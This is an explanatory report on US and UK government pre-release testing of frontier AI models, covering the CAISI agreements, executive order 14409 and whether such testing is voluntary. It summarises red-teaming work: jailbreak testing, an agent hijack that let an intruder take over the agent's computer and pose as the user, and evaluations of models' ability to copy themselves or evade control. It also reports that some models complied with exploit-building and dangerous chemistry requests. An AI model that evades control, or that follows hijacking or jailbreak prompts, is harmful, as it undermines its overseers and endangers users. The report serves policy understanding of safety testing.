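# Government testing of frontier AI models before release: voluntary or compulsory

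## What governments ask for, and what makes a request compulsory

Pre-release testing of an AI model is evaluation by someone outside the company that built it, before the model is generally available. Since 2023 the governments of the United States and the United Kingdom have asked leading AI companies to let officials test their frontier models before release. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The officials mostly want to know whether a new model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon, and whether it could escape its developer's control. Companies have usually agreed. Officials and companies call most of this testing "voluntary", but how free the companies were to refuse has varied considerably from one request to the next.

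Two technical bodies, neither of them a regulator, do most of the testing. The US body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) until June 2025, and NIST's newest notices use the initials CAISSI, apparently a new name for the same body. The UK body is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

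The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, involves two other American bodies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD). The NSA, which runs US signals intelligence, decides which models are "covered frontier models", meaning those whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. The ONCD coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House.

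### What a tester does with an unreleased model

Testers need access to a model, but they don't need to hold a copy. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff sent their questions over a cloud interface, as a customer would. But testers often get a different version of the model from the one customers use. Companies add safeguards, which are training and filters that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. A model that refuses to write attack code scores zero on a test of writing attack code, even if it is able to write it. Testers therefore ask for versions with the safeguards turned down, and developers "frequently" supply them, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026).

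Some testers get much more than that. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave both institutes model versions ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, its list of prohibited requests, and live scores from its misuse filters. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access. OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of its internal monitoring models and switched off the system that would normally have banned the testers' accounts. Real attackers have none of these advantages, as OpenAI pointed out, so a weakness that AISI found this way may be much harder for anyone else to find.

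US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes an early joint exercise by the two institutes. The basic test methods it shows have changed little since 2024. Testers asked the model questions with known answers. They also gave it software tools and a task and measured how far it got, and scientists watched it work. Other staff did red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking the model to find "jailbreaks", or prompts that get past its safeguards.

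For cyber risk, US AISI gave the model 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 32.5% of them, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. The tests have since become much harder. In a joint assessment that CAISI (2026) published in July, the two institutes used a simulated corporate network that takes a human expert 32 steps and about 20 hours to break through. The most capable US models completed 28.5 of those steps on average. Biological testing in 2024 used multiple-choice questions about research tasks. US AISI also tested the model with bioinformatics tools, and it sometimes beat human experts when it used them. CAISI also covers chemical risks.

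Loss of control is harder to test for directly. For this risk, UK AISI studies how well systems can do their own AI research, copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. The closest test in the 2024 exercise was a set of tasks in which the model had to improve another machine-learning model. It achieved 57% of the best human improvement, compared with 48% for the best earlier model. These tasks measure a skill the model would need to escape human control, but testers still have to guess whether it would ever use it.

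Finally, the testers report their findings to the developer, as both institutes did with Anthropic before the 2024 release. Other parts of government may also learn the results. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials from several agencies who can take part in the tests and comment on them, and some of the work can happen on classified systems. The British institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The public learns the results last, if at all. UK AISI withheld its 2024 biology results, and the more than 40 evaluations that CAISI had completed by May 2026 include some on models that are still unreleased.

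### Why the date of the test matters

Before release, a company can still retrain the model, strengthen its filters or delay the launch, and defenders can prepare for misuse. Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, two policy writers, argue that AI companies learn what their models can do weeks or months before defenders get a chance to prepare. In *Kicking the Tires* (2026), they therefore propose a test two or three weeks before general release, so that a federal cybersecurity agency can help hospitals, utilities and local governments get ready.

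How much a delay in testing matters depends on who runs the model. If the company hosts it, a late test can still help. CAISI had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025 but attacked the finished product after launch. It found two flaws that together let an intruder take over the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of learning about it, but the released product had been vulnerable until then.

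Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. The developer cannot fix copies that other people have downloaded. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, its staff downloaded the weights from a public website and ran them on their own servers. They needed nobody's consent, but the model was already public, so their findings could not have prevented its release. The Chinese company Moonshot AI put its model Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their joint assessment on 23 July, after the model went online but before the weights were due.

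Early testing also has weaknesses. Time is short, which is why the institutes called their 2024 findings preliminary. OpenAI has argued that continuing work yields more than a single test before launch. That view suits a company with launch dates to keep, but OpenAI's experience with AISI over the summer of 2025 supports it. Their work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, with fixes and retests along the way. Release may also be the wrong moment to focus on. A company may use a powerful model internally for months beforehand, and Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warn in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* that the government may not know what such a model can do until the company announces it.

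### Four questions about any request

The tests look much alike whoever arranges them, so describing the test does not settle whether it is voluntary. Four questions do most of that work:

1. Who asked?
2. What written instrument governs the test?
3. What happens in law if the company refuses?
4. Can the government delay or stop the release?

Who makes the request matters because some officials can influence whether a company is fined or wins contracts. CAISI cannot fine anyone or award a large contract, but the White House has influence over agencies that can. Access under the June 2026 order is formally optional, but TechTarget noted that nobody yet knows whether it will be optional in practice for companies that sell to federal agencies or hope to.

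A government may put its request in a signed agreement, an executive order, a statute, a licence condition or sometimes just an email. The document should state how long the access lasts and who will see the results, but outsiders cannot always check these terms. For example, the White House finished its framework for voluntary testing in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

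A test is compulsory rather than voluntary if the law penalizes developers who refuse it or bars them from releasing the model, even if they are on good terms with the government.

The power to control a model's release is separate from the power to order a test. A legislature could fine companies for refusing a test and still let them choose their own launch dates. A government that cannot order a test might still be able to delay a model by other means, such as an export control order, by which the Commerce Department requires a licence before foreign persons may receive a technology. Officials may also simply object. In spring 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give 70 more organisations early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, and *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* left open whether the administration had any authority to limit the distribution.

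### Formal is not the opposite of voluntary

Tests can be classified by how they come about. Testing is *formal* when it takes place under standing written terms, *ad hoc* when it is done in response to a single request without such terms, and *company-initiated* when the developer arranges it.

The other describes the company's freedom to refuse. A test is *compulsory* when the law requires it and refusal carries a penalty or a bar on release. It is *voluntary* when it depends on the company's consent and the law does not penalize refusing or withdrawing. *Informal pressure* is an official request that the company has no legal duty to accept but has practical reasons not to refuse. A test done under informal pressure is still legally voluntary, so the label "voluntary" alone is a poor guide to how free the company was to refuse.

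A hypothetical company, Larch, plans to release a model on 1 March. Over two weeks in February, three government engineers log in to a version without safeguards, run forty hacking tasks and send Larch ten pages of findings. The test is the same in every row below.

| Who asked | Written instrument | If Larch refuses | Power to stop the release | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The testing institute | Standing agreement that either side may leave | No legal penalty | None | Formal, voluntary |
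| The testing institute | One email | No legal penalty | None | Ad hoc, voluntary |
| The ministry about to choose Larch for a big contract | One email | No legal penalty, but Larch may lose the contract | None in law | Ad hoc, informal pressure |
| Nobody: Larch offered | Terms for this one test | Does not arise | None | Company-initiated, voluntary |
| A regulator | Statute and its rules | A fine | Only if the statute provides it | Formal, compulsory |

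The first row confuses people most often, because a signed agreement is usually binding on some points but can still leave the company free to send no model at all. It can, for example, bind both sides to secrecy and settle who may read the results. Someone might be taken to court for breaking the secrecy clause, but not for declining to share the next model. Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government* reported that US AISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 to enable "formal collaboration". OpenAI later called its own agreement "voluntary", which does not contradict that description.

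The pressure in the third row is harder to recognise from outside because it may never appear in writing, and it need not involve a threat. Ball and Frazier, who favour voluntary testing, argue that agreeing to a test spares a company the headline about a lab that skipped the federal test before a wave of cyberattacks, and makes a compulsory regime less likely. These are good reasons to agree, but they depend on the company expecting something worse if too many companies refuse.

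### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

The first public promises came on 21 July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted a set of commitments at the White House. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies agreed to internal and external red-teaming of every major new model, "drawing on independent domain experts", and to share information about risks with governments. They did not promise any government access to an unreleased model, and PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the commitments left open who would do the auditing. Governments came closer to securing such access that November at Bletchley Park, where Britain held the first AI Safety Summit and launched its institute, but the UK government published two different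 accounts of what was agreed. In its *Safety Testing* (2023), political leaders and AI companies only "recognised the importance" of working together on tests before and after deployment. In the chair's summary, countries and companies agreed to "state-led testing" of the next models before release. Neither text contains a penalty or a procedure. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed a longer set of voluntary commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", including any by their home governments, and to explain how, "if at all", governments take part in assessing their models. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that is the US government, and the Seoul text covers the British institute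 only as one of the "other bodies their governments deem appropriate".

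## The US testing agreements with AI companies

On 29 August 2024 NIST announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had each signed a memorandum of understanding with US AISI, the body that later became CAISI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after their public release. The memoranda named the tester, whereas the Seoul text, three months earlier, had left companies to judge which outside evaluations were appropriate. The institute and the companies would also research ways to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

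NIST presented the memoranda as building on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and on the White House commitments of that year. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the agreements continued. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But the department still instructed CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also instructed CAISI to assess the AI systems of rival countries, to look for hidden backdoors in them, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies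 by foreign governments".

On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson said the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST did not say which terms had changed. Axios also noted that the announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering pre-clearance of new models. The reports probably didn't prompt the agreements, since three companies could hardly have negotiated them overnight, but the companies may have known that officials were discussing something stricter.

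The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, and its recent notices use the new initials, CAISSI. Its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the 2025 instructions almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre's tasks still include voluntary agreements with developers.

### How a test proceeds

A test under these agreements begins when a developer gives CAISI access to a major new model. NIST has not said publicly what counts as "major", or how long before release the developer must give access. The June 2026 executive order mentions a period of up to 30 days, but without a published minimum, outsiders can't tell whether CAISI typically gets a month with a model or a few days.

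Testers may get a version of a model with only some of its safeguards turned off. For its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without the filters that screen questions and answers, but with their refusal training still in place. These models' scores may be somewhat too low, since a model could have refused a task it was able to do.

Officials from other agencies may also take part through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. NIST described the taskforce's members only as interagency experts on national security. In his 2025 statement, Lutnick told CAISI to work with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies, so specialists from some of these will probably learn about a developer's model.

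Using classified systems for part of the work makes sense for evaluations involving weapons, because a realistic test question may contain secret information. But CAISI's instructions are to lead unclassified evaluations, and NIST has not said who leads the classified ones or whether the developer sees their full results.

Confidentiality is the least clear part of the agreements. NIST has said that they support information-sharing, but not which agencies may receive a company's information, how long they must keep it secret, or whether the company can block publication. In practice CAISI has been discreet. By May 2026 it had carried out more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and NIST did not name those models.

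In return, the company gets the findings and advice on how to make the model safer. NIST wrote in May of "driving voluntary product improvements", so the company decides which flaws to fix before launch. The company also gets one main point of contact in the federal government for testing, which may be useful if it would otherwise hear from several agencies at once.

### The published evaluations

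NIST did not say how many of those 40 or more evaluations took place before release, and only a handful are public. These include the 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent. But the full model assessments on NIST's list of the centre's news since its 2025 renaming are of Chinese models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. CAISI can download most such models without asking anyone. The agreements with American developers matter to these assessments mainly because CAISI needs American models for comparison, and presumably needs the developers' help to switch off their filters.

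The GLM-5.2 report makes one such comparison. One of its tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Testers check for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice, and the score is the share of these that the model achieves.

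| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks, public) | 21.4% | 57.2% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3% | 65.6% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| PortBench (programming, private) | 41.7% | 80.1% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming, public) | 75.3% | 89.6% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions, public) | 91.4% | 92.9% | 90.9% | 95.5% |

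The results of the two programming tests are a good reason for government testers to have their own questions. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On the public programming test, it trailed Opus 4.8 by about 12 points. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, it trailed by 19, and CAISI found it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. Public questions may have been in a model's training data, so a good score on them can exaggerate its ability. But the tests also differ in content, which may explain part of the difference in results.

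CAISI combines many scores into one using item response theory, a method psychologists developed for human exams. Each model *i* gets a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The model's assumed probability of solving the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so it is 50% when capability equals difficulty. CAISI then estimates the values that best fit the actual results. Its overall ranking used results from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. A 400-point lead on the scale CAISI plots multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points ahead would succeed about 91% of the time on a task that the weaker model solves half the time.

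By this measure GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. These figures help officials estimate how long an American lead lasts, but a single number per model can't show differences between specific skills. For example, GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview at hacking puzzles but fell well behind it at building attacks.

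CAISI tested safeguards separately, this time using the versions of the American models that ordinary customers get. It sent each model 30 openly malicious hacking requests, first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which ask for a working attack without stating a criminal purpose. A model's refusals may depend more on how a request sounds than on what the answer would let someone do.

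The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 two weeks later was narrower. On the simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps and GLM-5.2 averaged 11, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. It scored 32% on ExploitBench but never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choice on the target, which the leading models achieved for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. CAISI cautioned that the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there shows only that a model can attack small, weakly defended systems.

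### The legal footing

NIST called the 2024 agreements memoranda of understanding, and the spokesperson quoted by Axios used the same term for the updated versions. For Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, NIST wrote only of "agreements", which may well be the same kind of document. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as "non-legally binding". That would be normal, since organisations often use a memorandum of understanding to record what each side intends to do without creating legally enforceable duties. CAISI also has one with another federal body, the General Services Administration, to support the evaluation of AI the government is considering buying. A document's title doesn't determine its legal force, so outsiders would need the text to confirm Jackson's description.

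CAISI works with some other partners under a different contract, a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), in which government and private staff do research together. It has CRADAs with OpenMined, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. The agreement with Scale dates from February 2025 and produced its first public test, DualChem, in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). DualChem has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. The best answered roughly 67% correctly, and models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. CRADAs help CAISI make better tests, but they don't give it early access to other companies' models.

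NIST cited no statute for the developers' agreements in either announcement, so it is unclear which one it relies on. In 2024 it pointed to Biden's order and the companies' promises, and in 2026 to the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. An agency can follow its secretary's directives, but they don't oblige a private company to hand over a model. NIST doesn't appear to have published the text of any of the agreements, so their duration and exit terms are unknown. If the memoranda are non-binding, as Jackson reported, a company could stop sending models regardless of the exit terms.

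NIST has not claimed that CAISI can delay a release. The centre's published tasks are testing, research, voluntary standards and coordination with other agencies, not licensing. On the available evidence, the agreements are formal and voluntary. The best practical evidence is that Meta released its Muse Spark model in April 2026 and still had no agreement with CAISI two months later.

### The call on Meta

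By June 2026, Meta was the only one of the largest American developers that had not agreed to give CAISI early access to its models (The Next Web, 2026). *The New York Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials were pressing Meta to join OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft in doing so, according to Quartz (2026). Meta spokesperson Francis Brennan told the newspaper that the company was working through the details and that "we hope to sign the agreement soon".

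This was informal pressure to enter a voluntary agreement. Meta had no legal duty to sign, and the press accounts mention no threat. But five competitors had already agreed, the president had signed an order on frontier models three weeks earlier, and Meta had to explain itself to a national newspaper. It had much more to lose by refusing than by signing a memorandum that did not affect its launch dates.

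It is unclear whether Meta ever signed an agreement with CAISI. On 4 August it attended a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and others, where the companies agreed to a new voluntary framework for government review of frontier models (Fortune, 2026). That framework grew out of the June order and is separate from the CAISI agreements. Neither Meta nor NIST appears to have announced a CAISI agreement since the meeting.

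### The instruction to stop publishing

While some officials were asking Meta to open its models to CAISI, others in the administration told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 9 June 2026, citing unnamed sources. The pause was to last while the government put the June order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the *Journal*'s account, named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

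The reported reason was growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. This makes some sense, because a detailed report on what a model can do might tell an attacker which model to try, and for what. But the *Journal* also described a dispute over responsibilities, in which some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The available accounts don't show how much each factor mattered.

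Senator Ted Budd (2026) objected in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director. He supported a role for the NSA and accepted that advanced models raise security problems. But he argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid them. He asked that CAISI be free to publish its research "to the extent possible".

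CAISI was soon publishing again, at least about Chinese models. It finished its work on GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published the summary, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on 17 July, about five weeks after the *Journal*'s report. Its Kimi K3 assessment followed within a week. On 17 September it published an assessment of the next Z.ai model, GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) cited that assessment alongside their own tests at Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. CAISI has also continued to publish guidance on testing. On 24 November, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already do.

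These dates are hard to reconcile with an Associated Press report of 8 November, carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". Taken literally, that is wrong, but it may be true of research on American models. NIST's list shows no new assessment devoted to one since June, although CAISI had published few of those before. Even so, the July report on GLM-5.2 included Mythos Preview's score for building attacks, and Mythos was one of the models behind the reported concern. Perhaps officials exempted reports on Chinese models, or relaxed the instruction within weeks. They don't appear to have announced an end to the instruction, so it is uncertain whether it still applies.

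The same Associated Press report raised doubts about CAISI's independence. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

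If the account of the new reporting line is right, a developer may hesitate to refuse a request from CAISI if it thinks the White House will hear of the refusal. It could turn down a small technical office without much fear of the consequences. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worried that officials might soften test results to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

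## The June 2026 executive order and its unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second route for pre-release testing, alongside the CAISI agreements. Those agreements cover several kinds of risk, and a civilian agency runs them. The new route covers only how good a model is at hacking, and the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, has the central role. The published order is short and leaves most of the detail to a "voluntary framework", which agencies had 60 days to write. They finished on time, but the White House has shown the framework only to a group of companies.

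### What section 3 sets up

Section 3 contains the testing provisions and gives the work jointly to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency that helps defend government networks and essential services. The three agencies must consult several White House officials and the Commerce Secretary, who acts through NIST.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had led much of the government's response to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), which may explain the Treasury's unexpected role here. Another part of the order puts the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer"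 feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) questioned the Treasury's expertise.

Under section 3(a), the agencies build a classified benchmark to measure a model's hacking ability and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order gives no number or description for the threshold, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that it too is classified. The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Pentagon. The list does not include NIST, although its centre, CAISI, had been testing frontier models since 2024.

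The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director sets the threshold, decides which models pass it, or does both. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), took it to mean both. That is probably right, since somebody has to apply the threshold to models and the order names nobody else.

Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company is not guaranteed to learn how its model scored. The White House fact sheet issued with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, described a benchmark "against which industry may assess their models". Companies can use the benchmark that way only if officials show them the tests or run the tests for them.

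Section 3(b) describes the voluntary framework, through which developers "would be able to" ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the trusted partners that get the model next. This wording does not require developers to do any of these things.

The trusted partners are there to defend critical infrastructure by patching their systems before attackers get a similar model. Anthropic had already tried this with Mythos. It held the model back from general release and shared a preview with 150 organisations involved in cyber defence, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Under the order, the company and the government plan this kind of staged release together. The order contains no criteria for choosing the partners and doesn't specify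 who decides if the company and the government disagree.

Government access must come with "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, as well as protection against insiders who might leak or steal a model. The order leaves the framework to define these protections. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that participating companies might face probing questions about their models' architecture and training data, and that collecting these details on federal systems could attract hackers.

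### When the 30 days run

Much of the press reported that the government would get up to 30 days with a model before its public release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, described it that way, and so did Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. But under section 3(b) the access comes in the period before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The public may have to wait considerably longer than the partners do. (The word "other" suggests that the drafters counted the government as a trusted partner too.)

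Suppose a company plans to give a covered model to some banks and power companies on 10 September and to everyone else on 1 October. According to the usual press account, government access would begin on 1 September at the earliest. Under the order's wording, it could begin as early as 11 August, 51 days before the public release. The company would then need a testable model three weeks sooner. Officials would see the model before the partners did, and could use what they learned when helping to choose the partners.

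The order sets no length for the trusted-partner stage. It also doesn't address a company that skips this stage and releases its model to everyone at once, though the 30 days would then presumably run to the public release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company that offered officials three days would still be within the order's terms.

The framework may have changed the timing. People briefed on it told Axios about a 30-day "pre-release" review, but it is unclear from the published accounts which release they meant.

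### What sections 3(c) and 5(a) promise a company

An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only where a law gives the president that power. Order 14409 cites no law that lets the president require companies to submit models. Section 3(c) also says that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models.

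Section 3(c) rules out only one possible source of authority for a mandatory licensing process, so an agency with a different source could still try to create one. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that the order "explicitly prohibits" such a process, which is broader than what the section does.

Section 5(a) makes this clearer by saying that nothing in the order affects "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". Most executive orders contain a clause like this, so it isn't evidence of a hidden plan, but it means that the Commerce Department kept its power over exports and the Pentagon kept its power over its own contracts. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used an export control order against Anthropic's newest models, and section 3(c) did not prevent it.

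Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A company that thought an agency had in effect turned the framework into a licensing requirement would therefore have to sue under some other law.

A company that declines to take part can therefore expect that no agency will use section 3 to fine it or block its release. But it has no guarantee that agencies won't act against its model in other ways, that the president won't amend the order, or that officials won't hold the refusal against it when it later seeks something from them.

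Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck thinks a voluntary review is the most the president can do without Congress. Hogue-Spears argued in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that current national-security law gives officials no clear way to force a company to hand over a model. That may well be right, but a developer that fears an export control order still has a strong reason to volunteer.

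As written, the order makes testing formal and voluntary. Whether testing also involves informal pressure depends on how officials use the powers that section 5(a) preserves.

### From 90 days to 30

The White House had considered going further. In early May, officials were weighing an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new models, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, publicly suggested a process like the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, criticised the idea sharply on social media.

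Agencies also fought over who would do the testing. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep the lead, while the intelligence agencies wanted the job themselves, Kahn wrote, citing *The Washington Post*. The intelligence agencies had a reasonable case, since CAISI's experts may lack access to classified information or the advanced hacking expertise found elsewhere in government. By the week of the planned signing, officials expected the NSA to play a key role and perhaps run the classified tests, according to Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

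Accounts of the May draft differ on how long before public release companies would share their models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 20 May, reported "at least 90 days". Kahn reported "up to 90 days", as did the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), which compared the draft with the signed order. "Up to" is probably correct, since Axios was relying on a summary of the draft. The difference matters because a 90-day minimum would have delayed some launches by months.

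Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, with technology executives beside him. He called off the signing a few hours beforehand, when some of them were already on their way to Washington. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and the investor David Sacks had spoken to Trump between the previous night and that morning, according to Axios. Sacks had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March but remained influential. Earlier that week he had reportedly told officials that he wouldn't oppose the framework. Then, according to a *Politico* story that Kahn cited, he warned Trump that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing system, and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory. Semafor reported that the lobbying succeeded partly because it reached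 sympathetic officials, some of them at the National Economic Council, whose director had suggested the drug-approval idea.

The industry was divided over the order. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for it. Trump also faced pressure from his own supporters to do more. That week, Steve Bannon and more than 60 others signed an open letter urging him to have the government test and approve powerful models before release.

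The order he signed twelve days later was much the same, but BGR identified two notable changes. The final order cut the government's access from 90 days to 30, though some people in the industry had pushed for 14. It also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult, which gave NIST a small part in the new system.

Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because AI companies could now "comply with the voluntary framework without delaying new model releases". If companies were really free to say no, a 90-day review would have delayed only those that agreed to it, so Sacks seems to have assumed that the leading companies would feel they had to take part.

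### The framework that the companies saw

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework had been ready by the 1 August deadline but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

Reports differ on who had read it by then. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor wrote on the morning of 4 August that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be true if the companies commented on an early version and officials then withheld the final one until the meeting that day.

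Meta and other leading companies agreed to the framework at that staff-level White House meeting. Forlini reported that Microsoft and some smaller companies also attended. But a source quoted in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework itself. Nolan did not report that anyone signed anything. Eight days later, the White House was still deciding what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

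By then, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* had reported, citing three sources, that the framework would not be made public. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and many observers had expected to read the framework. Asked about this, a White House official said that just because something is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

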